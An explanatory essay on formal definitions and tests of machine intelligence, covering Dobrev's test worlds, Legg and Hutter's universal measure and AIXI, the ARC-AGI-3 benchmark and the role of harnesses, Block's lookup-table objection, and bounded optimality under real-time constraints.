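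In 2013, Dobrev offered two definitions of a fatal error. The first is a group of states that the program can't leave and where the rewards are lower than elsewhere. The second is a step that reduces the greatest success the program can still expect in its life. The two definitions aren't equivalent when life is finite. If a life in the food world lasts 99 steps, the program can get at most 50 meals. If it stays on the left at the first step, it can get at most 49. The second definition counts this step as a fatal error, but the first doesn't, because the program isn't trapped anywhere.

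The games of 2005 were independent, so losing one didn't affect the next and no error could be fatal. Dobrev gave up this protection in the final version, where the world's tape keeps its contents between games. He no longer thought it necessary to exclude fatal errors, because a finite life limits the time for learning anyway. In 2018, he added that the test consists of many lives, so fatal errors in a few of them hardly change the average.

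### Choosing the worlds and their weights

A program can't learn anything if every possible world has the same weight. For every world that continues a given history with "food", another has the same history but continues with "blank". With equal weights, "food" and "blank" are always equally likely, whatever has happened before.

Dobrev avoids this with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more probable. His 2005 test worlds are the Turing machines of size 20 or less. Size is the number of states plus a measure of how many random choices the table contains. All the machines have equal weight, but a simple world counts for more because more machines produce it.

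We can see how much more by counting. For the smallest alphabet, Dobrev assumes five tape symbols. A deterministic machine with 20 states then has 20 × 5 = 100 entries in its table. Each entry can be any of 20 × 5 × 2 = 200 instructions, which makes 200¹⁰⁰ machines, a number with 231 digits. (By his own rules there should be at least six symbols, five inputs and the empty cell, which gives 240¹²⁰.)

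If a world needs only 19 of the states, the five entries for the unused state can be anything. All 200⁵, or 320 billion, ways to fill them in give the same world. Each additional unused state multiplies the world's weight by roughly the same factor.

### The 70% pass mark

Dobrev gives a score of 50% to programs that always emit the same symbol or choose at random, because every test world has a counterpart with victory and loss swapped throughout its table. A program that ignores its inputs wins in one world as often as it loses in the other.

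The pass mark of 70% depends on the assumption that TD5 scores about 80%. Dobrev does not prove this, and says that if TD5 scores below 70%, no program satisfies the definition and the mark must be lowered.

In 2018, Dobrev observed that in many randomly generated worlds a program always wins or always loses, whatever it does. In such worlds, every program scores 50% on average. If they make up 60% of the test, even a program that wins every game in the other worlds scores only 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70%. Dobrev requires more than 70%, so no program could pass. He removed these worlds from the 2018 test but kept the 70% pass mark, which he calls arbitrary.

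This definition lets us estimate a program's score by running it in a random sample of worlds. With 1,000 worlds, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. The 2018 version fixes one sample of 1,000 worlds so that every program takes the same test.

A program can cheat on a fixed test or on any finite set of worlds. Dobrev describes a "cramming" program written specially for the test worlds, like a student who has memorised all the exam answers. To rule out such programs, he prefers the shortest and most efficient program that passes. If there are enough worlds, a program that stores the answers will be longer than one that learns.

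### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter started with ten definitions by psychologists and others, and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has weight 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has weight of about one in a million. The sum includes every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1.

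The limit on total reward replaces a discount factor, which would reduce the value of later rewards. With a factor of 0.95, an agent effectively plans only about 20 steps ahead, and for any fixed factor, some task requires planning further ahead.

The measure ranks simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that records which actions earned a reward after which observations scores higher than one that acts at random, and higher than the chess computer Deep Blue, which plays one complicated game extremely well but can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. An agent that also remembers the previous step scores higher still.

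AIXI achieves the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every environment that fits its history, weights each by its simplicity, works through all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

For the same reason, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition differs from a test, which can only sample what the definition covers. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the measure "is not straightforward".

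Dobrev wrongly objected that the sum is infinite for every program, because the number of descriptions grows exponentially with their length. Legg and Hutter use a machine on which no program is the beginning of another, and this restriction keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. For example, if the only programs are 0, 10 and 11, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1.

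Dobrev's better argument, about learning, is that an agent that misses a reward may never be able to make up for it if the total reward has a limit and no reward is negative. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns 2⁻ᵏ at step k if its action differs from the previous one. It can learn to alternate, but after ten steps less than a thousandth of the total reward is left. This weakens the measure but doesn't make it meaningless, as Dobrev claimed it did, because other environments give rewards later and leave more time to learn.

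The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

### The definition of 2022

Dobrev's 2022 definition removes the restrictions on the worlds and on the length of life. For each number k, Dobrev takes all worlds whose Turing machine has k states, gives them equal weight and finds the best grade a policy can expect. Dobrev then defines the best policy overall using the limit of these grades as k grows. An AI is a computable policy sufficiently close to that best policy.

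Dobrev measures how close two policies are by adding up the differences between their grades, number by number, giving each difference half the weight of the one before. The policies are close if the running total always stays within ε of zero. Suppose the food world were the only world. P1's grade is 1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and P2's is 1/3, 1, 0, 0, 1, …. The total starts at 1/6 and peaks at 1/6 + 1/8, or about 0.29, so P2 would count as AI only if ε were larger than that. Dobrev doesn't specify ε, so the definition still has no threshold for counting a policy as AI.

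| | Dobrev, 2005 | Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Dobrev, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Turing machines up to size 20 | all computable environments with total reward up to 1 | Turing machines with k states, as k grows |
| Weights | equal for each machine | halved for each extra bit | equal for each machine |
| Life | 100 games | endless | endless |
| Pass mark | 70% | none | "sufficiently" close to the best |

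Dobrev proves none of the paper's five numbered statements. Statement 1 is that his program, a more elaborate version of TD6, comes as close as we like to the best policy if it looks far enough ahead. Statement 4 is the equivalent for worlds with chance.

Statement 1 has a gap. At each step, the program considers only the simplest worlds that fit its history. At the first step the history is empty, so these are the simplest worlds of all, and looking further ahead doesn't add any others. The best policy takes complicated worlds into account from the start, so the program may choose a different first output from the best policy. If the program's output leads into a pit, it can't recover.

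According to Statement 2, the definitions with and without chance are the same. That claim depends on Statement 3, which concerns a string of 0s and 1s in which 1s occur with frequency p. If the simplest machine that generates the string keeps running, the next digit should be 1 with probability p. Dobrev suggests testing this by experiment.

Statement 5 is the claim that the definition doesn't depend on the language used to describe worlds. Dobrev suspects that nobody can prove it, so he compares it to Church's thesis.

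### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, but this usually matters little for Kolmogorov complexity, K. If we change the machine, the shortest program for any string grows by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can make the new machine simulate the old one. Legg and Hutter relied on this when they chose K.

The intelligence scores that Legg and Hutter defined in 2007 depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that choosing a different machine can reverse the ranking of agents.

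Suppose AIXI's first output is "stay". We can choose a new reference machine that assigns 99% of the weight to a single environment. This environment gives the maximum reward forever if the first output is "move", and never gives any reward if it is "stay". The other environments share the remaining 1%. With these weights, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while P1, which always outputs "move", scores at least 0.99.

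An AIXI that used the new machine for its own predictions would move first. But Leike and Hutter prove that, whichever machine we use for scoring, some AIXI built on another machine scores close to the minimum. They also prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Nobody has a satisfactory test of naturalness that would let us exclude such machines as contrived, though Leike and Hutter call theirs unnatural. We could require that the new machine can imitate a standard one with a short program, but for one of their constructions, with a margin of 0.01, about seven extra bits are enough. We would also have to choose the standard machine.

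Their result makes Dobrev's Statement 5 doubtful too. Suppose that in some language, at every level of complexity, 99% of the descriptions were of the environment that punishes "stay". The best policy in that language would start with "move", whatever the best policy was in other languages. The statement seems to need a restriction to reasonable languages, which raises the same question of what counts as reasonable.

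### ARC-AGI-3

Another approach is to choose the worlds by hand and compare programs with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, a collection of small puzzle games that are new to the player.

Each turn, the program receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, or a short sequence of grids if something moves. It answers with one action. Depending on the game, it may press one of five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell, so there are at most 5 + 1 + 4,096 = 4,102 possible outputs. The game doesn't change until the program acts. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, just as small steps don't count in Dobrev's definition.

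Nobody tells the program the rules or the goal, so it has to work out what wins a level. Each game has at least six levels. The foundation measures how many actions a player needs to solve a game it hasn't played before, which penalises programs that try everything.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula. The score for a level is

(human actions / program's actions)²,

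with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the program needs 100, the program scores 1%. Later levels have more weight than earlier ones.

To guard against trivial programs, the designers also run random players for up to a million steps and check that they can't win any level after the first by luck, since such wins would defeat TD1. To check that two games are different, they look for one program that solves both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test uses an idea similar to Kolmogorov complexity.

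People are much better suited to these worlds than to random Turing machines. The worlds require an understanding of objects, basic geometry, simple physics and other agents' intentions, but not of language or cultural symbols. The foundation says people can solve all the games. A high score therefore means a program learns quickly in worlds that people can manage, which is closer to Dobrev's informal definition than to his formal ones.

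Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. The best AI model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 scored 0.50%, according to the rescored results in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. The previous record was 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on 3 September. It scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness.

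### Does the harness belong to the program?

A harness is the software that connects a language model to the game. It passes grids and actions between them and determines what information the model keeps from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The harness used for the 99.9% result relied on OpenAI's methods of managing the model's context, which is the text available to it at each turn.

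An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how much memory matters. It scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarising old context instead of cutting it off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

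Dobrev anticipated the difficulty in 2013 with an example. You decide to get a beer from the fridge, but ten seconds later, on your way there, you no longer know whether you wanted beer or milk. The decision was neither an input nor an output, so your history of inputs and outputs doesn't contain it. In principle, a deterministic program could recompute its earlier decision from the history, but a language model that chooses its words partly at random may decide differently the second time.

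Under the three assumptions, the harness is part of the program, because the world only sends grids and receives actions, and the program includes everything that turns grids into actions. The scores of 7.8% and 38.3% are therefore for two different programs that share a model.

ARC Prize asks a narrower question about how much of the intelligence is in the model and how much comes from the people who built the harness. With a harness made by hand for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reports. A system like this is an example of Dobrev's cramming program. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, excludes any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer if the testers state the settings and the cost.

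This rule can't exclude a model that was itself trained for the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and The Decoder points out that it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built around common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another game, with a more unusual combination of rules, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 5. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his benchmark can't identify the data Anthropic used.

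## Why researchers use the framing

The ARC Prize Foundation can compare people with programs because it counts their actions and doesn't ask how they chose them. Russell and Subramanian start from the same position. For them, what counts "in the first instance" is what an agent does, not whether it thinks. They see three advantages in leaving the inside open:

- Planning and reasoning become means to an end. They matter because they help an agent find the right thing to do.
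- Researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who held that a system can do the right thing without planning or reasoning, can use the same definition.
- Designers have more freedom to decide what the agent's subsystems do, where their boundaries lie and how they connect.

Russell and Subramanian wanted to avoid a limitation of an older definition of rationality, which they trace to John McCarthy in 1958. Under that definition, an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals, which makes sense only for systems with beliefs and goals. Program P1, which always moves, has neither, yet no program has higher long-run success in the food world.

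Russell and Subramanian ignore the agent's insides only "in the first instance." They mention chess programs that would choose the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. To rule these out, they have to consider the program and the machine that runs it.

### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaviour can't settle whether something is intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Their machine looks up what the two sides have typed so far and replies with the next line of a conversation that begins that way. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought the intelligence was the programmers' and the machine had none of its own.

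We can build the same kind of table for any policy if life has a limited length. P2 needs seven rows for three steps. For fifty steps with two input symbols, the table has 2⁵⁰ − 1 rows, or about 10¹⁵. In 2018 Dobrev counted as AI any program that carries out an AI strategy for the first 1,000 games, so he would have to count one that looks up every move in such a table.

Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but he thought this was irrelevant to what intelligence is. Dobrev's closest example is the cramming program, or "crammer", which fails when the tester adds new worlds. Block's machine has a table containing a good answer for every situation that can arise within the time limit, so no further test exposes it.

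Dobrev prefers the shortest and most efficient program that passes, which also counts against the table, because a table with 10¹⁵ rows is far longer than a program that learns. But a policy doesn't include the program's length or its running time in small steps, so anyone who answers Block this way accepts that something besides the outputs matters.

The 2022 definition allows another reply because it assumes the interaction never ends. A program is a finite text, so any table it contains must run out. If the table covers a million steps and the program repeats one symbol after that, it will do poorly in the long run in most environments where success requires learning. Block could answer that human lives end too, and that we don't wait forever before we call someone intelligent.

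The objection therefore counts against the claim that intelligence is only a policy. It does little to weaken the framing as a way to test real programs, because they are much too small to store an answer for every situation.

### Learning and prior knowledge

Dobrev wants to define the ability to learn separately from knowledge. The stepwise form helps because the exchange has a beginning. Any knowledge the program has before then must come from its text, and it can learn about its world only through the exchange.

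A third program, P3, shows the difference. It moves until it first receives "food" and then stays for one step to see what happens. If it receives "food" again, it stays forever. Otherwise it always moves. Here is the long-run success of the three programs in the food world and in the version where the food on the right never runs out:

| Program | Food world | Food never runs out |
|---|---|---|
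| P1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| P3 | 1/2 | 1 |

P1 suits one world and P2 the other. P3 does as well as the better of the two in each world, and its experiment leaves it at most one meal behind P1 in the food world.

Turing also considered this kind of separation. Dobrev notes that, near the end of the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing asked why people shouldn't simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's. Dobrev criticises the psychologist Douglas Detterman's later proposal to give computers human intelligence tests, because such tests allow no time for learning and reward skill at finding facts, which computers have without being intelligent.

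Dobrev sees little point in comparing a learner with a chess program. The chess program will win at first because the learner still has to learn the game, and it may keep some advantage even after the learner's training, much as specialised hardware outperforms a general computer. He also objects to giving early rewards more weight than later ones, since the program knows least in its early steps. He compares this to judging adults by how often they wet the bed as babies.

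The framing permits this separation but doesn't enforce it. A programmer can put any amount of knowledge into a program, and the world receives only the outputs. Even P3 relies on its programmer's knowledge that there are just two possibilities. If food appeared only after the program had stayed for two steps in a row, P3 would move forever and never get any. To measure learning, a tester therefore needs worlds that the programmer couldn't prepare for.

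People don't provide a clear standard either. Dobrev says that even a newborn baby has had some training in the womb. Dobrev observed in 2005 that humans take about a year to learn to walk, much longer than most animals, so learning quickly isn't the same as being intelligent.

### Converting other problems into steps

Hutter claims that every AI problem fits the stepwise form, and he supports the claim by converting several standard problems.

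In sequence prediction, a program has to guess each bit of a sequence before it sees it. In Hutter's conversion, the program's output is its guess and its input is a reward, 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Because a bit has only two possible values, the program can infer the correct one from the reward, so the environment doesn't need to send it separately.

Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The program doesn't know this, but it does know that there are three possibilities:

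- 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, with probability 1/4
- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, with probability 1/2
- 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with probability 1/4.

At each step, the program guesses the more probable bit:

| Step | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Output | Input | Bit the program infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
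| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward at step 2 rules out the row of zeros. The probabilities of the other two sequences rise from 1/4 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3, so the program guesses 0 at step 3. That guess is wrong, which rules out the alternating sequence, and the program makes no more mistakes. Its total reward is 5 out of 6.

The probability of a reward after guessing y is the probability that the next bit is y. At step 3, a guess of 0 earns a reward with probability 2/3 and a guess of 1 with probability 1/3. The guess doesn't affect the rest of the sequence, so the program can maximise its total reward by maximising the next reward at every step.

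Converting a problem to this form can weaken what researchers can prove about a program that doesn't know what kind of problem it faces. Hutter proves that a version of AIXI that looks only one step ahead makes at most 2ᴷ errors, up to a constant factor, when predicting a computable sequence of complexity K. A method designed only for prediction has a bound proportional to K. If K is 20 and we ignore the constants, the bound is about a million errors for AIXI and 20 for the specialised method. Hutter's proof for AIXI guarantees only that each error rules out at least one candidate program, whereas each error by the specialised method rules out half of them. Hutter suspects that AIXI does much better than his bound, but he couldn't prove it.

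Function minimisation means looking for the input that gives a function its lowest value. The program's output is a trial input y, the world returns f(y), and the reward is −f(y). Hutter's examples include finding the cheapest way to build a car and finding a molecule that tastes as much like strawberry as possible.

In this setting, a program needs to consider rewards beyond the next one. In another of Hutter's examples, the goal is to minimise f(y), where y can be 0 or 1 and each f(y) is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The program tries 0 and gets 2. The expected value for 1 is 2.5, which is worse, so a program that considers only the next step outputs 0 forever and never finds out whether f(1) is 1.

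Suppose the goal is the lowest possible total and n steps remain after the trial. If the program keeps choosing 0, the total is 2 + 2n. If it tries 1 once and then uses whichever input is better, the expected total is 2.5 + 1.75n, because there is a 1/4 chance that it can get 1 instead of 2 at each remaining step. The trial therefore lowers the expected total if n is greater than 2.

In supervised learning, a teacher supplies examples with correct answers. Hutter describes 18 objects that differ in size, colour and shape. The input can be an example, such as "big red circle, red", or a question, such as "big red circle, ?". After a question, the program's next output is its answer, which earns a reward of 1 if the object has that property, so "red", "big" and "circle" would all be correct here.

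Hutter expects AIXI to learn most of the properties from the examples, so it would need the rewards only to learn that it should use this knowledge to answer questions. If the environment sent only questions, AIXI would have to learn everything from the rewards, which would take much longer. This part of his argument is informal.

Converting problems into this form lets researchers study one kind of agent instead of a separate kind for each problem. It doesn't make the problems easier to solve. In the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of towns, the distances are already known, so the only difficulty is the calculation. Hutter calls it "overkill" to give such a problem to AIXI.

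### The thermostat

The framing fits every AI problem, but it also fits many things that aren't AI, so it can't distinguish AI from other things by itself. For example, a simple thermostat receives "cold" or "warm" and outputs "on" or "off". If we rename "blank" as "cold", "food" as "warm", "move" as "on" and "stay" as "off", P2's table becomes the thermostat's.

Hutter writes that his general form includes "any AI system (and also less intelligent systems)". In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he credits the agent view with bringing some order to the field's many problems, but calls it "only a framework" and not a complete theory of intelligence.

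Testing in several environments can distinguish the thermostat from a learner. Suppose someone connects the thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater. In a cold room, it keeps the cooler on, so the room gets colder. A program that was rewarded for "warm" and could learn from its results would discover that "on" now cools the room.

On a graded measure such as Legg and Hutter's, the thermostat still gets a low score. Hutter considers a graded measure more natural than dividing agents into intelligent and unintelligent ones, because any threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who is sure that a thermostat has no intelligence will want either a threshold or, like Block, a condition on what happens inside the agent.

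### Outputs that change later inputs

Dobrev (2018), in *How does the AI understand what's going on*, complains that most researchers regard AI as "a static function without memory". He means the usual way of training a program to classify things, in which researchers collect examples labeled yes or no, search a set of functions, such as neural networks, for one that fits the examples, and then apply it to new cases. Even if they keep improving the function, it is fixed at any given moment. Dobrev argues that the question of what is going on doesn't arise for a device without memory, because it has to treat the world as always being in the same state.

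It is hard to check whether "most" was true, because Dobrev cites a few papers but gives no count. Recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next, were already common. In 2019, Dobrev wrote that AI programs were great at recognising faces and voices but couldn't keep up a basic conversation, which he blamed on models without memory. Language models can now do this, but he may still be right about memory, because a language model's input is the text of the conversation so far. The model is a fixed function, but its answer depends on the history, as a policy's does.

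After "food", the best output is "move" in the food world and "stay" in the world where the food never runs out. A fixed function from the last input to the next output can't give both, but P3 can because it remembers the result of its experiment. In a single world that the programmer already knows, a fixed function may be enough, as P1 is in the food world.

Dobrev says that a program doesn't need memory if it sees the complete state of its world, but this is true only if the program already knows how the world works. His 2019 paper addresses this by distinguishing fixed memory, which stores the model of the world, from dynamic memory, which stores the current state. A complete view makes only the dynamic memory unnecessary, so P3 would still have to store whether the food lasts.

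A program can have a memory and still not influence its world. In his paper on IQ, Dobrev calls a program an "observer" if its outputs can affect its reward but not the state of the world. His example is a stock trader with a virtual wallet. The trader chooses a portfolio at every step and makes a virtual profit or loss, but these choices don't affect the prices.

Dobrev argues that the 1998 definition by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado covers only observers, which have to understand the world but not plan how to act in it. He considers understanding the world half of what AI must do. He also thinks a program that can't experiment is at a serious disadvantage in learning.

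The converted problems differ in how much the program's outputs affect its later inputs. The program that predicts bits has no effect on which bits come next. A program that minimises a function can't change the function, but its outputs determine which values it receives. In the food world, the outputs also change the environment, because more food appears only after the program has left and come back. The stepwise form covers all of these cases, while a fixed set of questions and answers covers only those in which the answers don't affect later questions.

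### Searching through all programs

A precise definition also lets researchers prove claims about AI programs. Russell and Subramanian use their definitions of agent and environment to prove that certain programs are the best possible for a given machine, and illustrate the results with an automated mail sorter.

Dobrev pointed out in 2004 that if we have a test that recognises AI, we can find an AI by testing all programs, from shortest to longest, until one passes. His proposed test uses worlds written by people. A candidate program gets time to learn in each world and must then reach a target, for example nine victories for every loss over the next hundred steps.

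If the test always ends with a verdict, the search is simple. If the test ends only for programs that pass, the search could run forever on the first program that fails. The standard solution is to alternate between tests. We run the first program's test for one step, then the first two programs' tests for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. Every program that can pass will eventually do so.

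Dobrev himself calls the search "useless" in practice. There are about 10³⁰¹ texts of fewer than 1,000 bits. Testing them all at a trillion per second would take about 10²⁸⁹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Searching the shortest programs first causes another difficulty. It helps against crammers, but a program that compares every strategy before it moves is also short. If the test sets no time limit, the search could return such a program, which would be too slow to use.

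Hutter includes a time limit and puts the search inside the agent. In each cycle, his agent AIXItl runs every program of up to l bits for at most t steps and uses the output of the best one. Each program must also estimate its future reward, and AIXItl considers a program only if it has a proof that the program doesn't overestimate. The calculation takes roughly t × 2ˡ steps per cycle, so a limit of 100 bits multiplies the time by about 10³⁰.

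Researchers disagree about whether an AI program too slow for any real computer would help anyone build a practical one. Dobrev recalls a colleague saying that AI, if ever created, would need an infinitely fast computer. Dobrev replied that if someone gave him the inefficient program, he would improve it until it ran on a real computer. Russell and Subramanian believe, though they say they can't prove it, that a design that gives the right answer too late may be a bad starting point for one that has to do its best in the time available.

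Approximations of AIXI provide some evidence for Dobrev's side. Hutter reports that one such agent, built by Joel Veness and colleagues, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These are small games, and the agent searches a much smaller class of models instead of all programs. Its success therefore supports starting from an ideal agent more than it supports searching through every program.

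## When the world does not wait for the program

Dobrev and Hutter can ignore speed because in both schemes the world waits while the program calculates, however long that takes. This suits noughts and crosses, if the opponent is willing to wait, but not driving a car. The waiting comes from how they both define a step and is not stated in the three assumptions.

TD5 compares every strategy before its first output, so it depends completely on the world waiting for it. A computer that tried one strategy in a trillion worlds per second would need about 10²¹⁸ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, to go through the deterministic test worlds with 20 states once. The delay doesn't lower TD5's score, because the first game starts only when TD5 makes a move. If Dobrev's estimate of that score is right, TD5 satisfies the 2005 definition. But he says it is definitely not what he wants: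 "We are looking for a program which can work in real time."

### Hutter's defence

Hutter treats learning from few interactions and computing quickly as separate questions, and calls this separation one of the key insights behind his theory. In his example, AIXI receives an RSA-encrypted message and the public key, which is the product of two large prime numbers. The rule "find the two primes, then decrypt" is very short, so AIXI needs little information to learn it, and in this sense decryption is easy. But carrying out the rule is extremely slow because it involves factorising the key.

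The separation is useful because a program can be good at one and bad at the other. But it works only if rewards don't depend on time. If the message gives the location of a meeting an hour from now, a program that decrypts it next year has failed, even if it needed very few examples.

Hutter agrees that computation time matters in the real world, and offers AIXItl as his answer. It does as well as the best agent with the same limits on length and time, "apart from time factor 2ˡ and a huge offset time". The offset comes from checking every possible proof up to some length. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of just 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, and checking them at a trillion per second would take about three times the age of the universe. AIXItl could therefore lose to programs it can otherwise match if the world keeps changing while it computes.

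### Computable and feasible policies

In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the environment can change while the program computes. If the program hasn't chosen an action by the end of a time step, it takes a null action or repeats its last one.

P1's slow twin calculates digits of π before each "move". Suppose it needs two time steps per decision and a null action counts as "stay". In the food world it then alternates between "stay" and "move", starting with "stay". It gets food at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on, so its long-run success is 1/4, while P1's is 1/2. If the machine repeats the last action instead, the twin moves at every step from the second onwards, and its long-run success is also 1/2. The default action can therefore matter as much as the program's speed.

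A policy is computable if some program eventually produces the right outputs. It is feasible on a machine M if some program produces them on M at the right time:

Feasible(M) = the set of all policies f such that some program l, running on M, carries out f.

This set is much smaller than the set of computable policies, and it depends on the machine. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with tournament chess on a personal computer. A programmer can write a program that searches every line of play to the end and then chooses the best move. But the program would keep calculating even after its flag fell, the signal that its time had run out and it had lost, so its policy is not perfect even though the moves it would eventually choose are.

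They use this to compare four standards of rationality:

- Perfect rationality means taking the best action at every moment. No program can do this in a non-trivial environment, because choosing takes time.
- Calculative rationality means eventually returning the action that would have been best when the calculation began. The chess program meets this standard.
- Metalevel rationality means choosing the best calculation for each decision as well as the best action. But choosing a calculation also takes time, often more than the original decision.
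- Bounded optimality means running the best program that the machine can run.

In symbols, a bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = the program l in L that gives the highest value of V(l, M, E),

where L is the set of programs that M can run and V is the expected performance of l on M in the environments E. Such a program always exists if L is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2⁶⁷'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different programs, a number with some 20 million digits, and at least one of them must score highest under tournament conditions. Finding it is another matter.

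Bounded optimality also requires us to rate a program together with the machine it runs on, because a different program may be best on a faster computer. Dobrev's first assumption, that an AI is a program, is then incomplete.

### What a calculation is worth

In the simplest case, each step of calculation has a fixed cost c, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting. A procedure that takes t steps and produces an action of quality q is then worth q − ct. Here are two procedures, and a program that runs both and uses the better result:

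| Procedure | Quality | Steps | Net value at 0.1 per step | Net value at 0.02 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Quick, then careful | 0.9 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.78 |

The careful procedure is better only if each step lowers the value by less than 0.05. Russell and Subramanian prove that when every step lowers the value by the same amount, the best program is a single procedure, the one with the highest value after subtracting this loss. With a known deadline, the best program is also a single procedure, the best one that finishes in time.

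When the deadline is unknown, running both procedures can be better than running either alone. Suppose that calculation carries no penalty, but the machine must act after 1 to 10 steps, each equally likely, using the best result it has by then. The quick procedure alone is worth 0.7. The careful one alone finishes in time with probability 0.6, so it is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the machine runs the quick one first, the careful one finishes in time with probability 0.5, and the two together are worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8.

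Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter works this way. A machine photographs each letter, reads the postcode and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has chosen a bin for the current letter or rejected it, the machine jams. In their simulation, the program could use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. Letters arrived at random intervals, but a signal announced each arrival, so the program could always act on its best result in time.

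The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular. These results come from a simulation with an assumed curve for accuracy, but they show that a program can gain from having a rough answer ready while it works on a better one.

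### Separate clocks

Wegner complained that Turing machines can't represent the passage of time, and Zimmermann and colleagues describe how this affects Hutter's scheme, which they call locally synchronous. The program and the world each have their own time, and only the exchange of symbols connects them. The program can't know whether the world produced the latest input "within a second or one billion years".

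In their alternative, the program and the world run on the same clock. The program can still carry out a long calculation, but until it finishes, the world keeps receiving the program's last output or a preliminary one. The clock also constrains the world, which can't take longer and longer to respond.

A shared clock makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of progress. Zimmermann and colleagues define adaptation as finding a better action for the same situation, and self-improvement as finding the same action sooner. If P1's slow twin rewrote itself as P1, nothing would change under Hutter's scheme, because the policy would be the same. With a shared clock and null actions that count as "stay", the program's success in the food world would double.

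Their machines have one weakness as a model of real time. A Moore machine makes one transition per tick, however many states it has, so a gigantic lookup table such as Block's machine would answer as quickly as P1. They acknowledge that a more realistic version should account for the space that states occupy and the time needed to reach them in a large memory.

### One time step to choose

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually made the world wait as well. They paused the simulation while the program chose an action, or made sure that choosing took negligible time. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proposed giving the program exactly one time step to choose. During that step, the environment changes in response to the previous action.

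The turn-based and real-time forms of interaction can provably represent each other. To describe a real-time world in the turn-based form, we include the pending action in the world's state. The food world then has six states instead of three, one for each combination of original state and pending action. To describe a turn-based game in the real-time form, we add a marker for whose turn it is, and the game changes only every second time step. The stepwise framing can therefore describe a world that doesn't wait, as long as the program can answer within one step.

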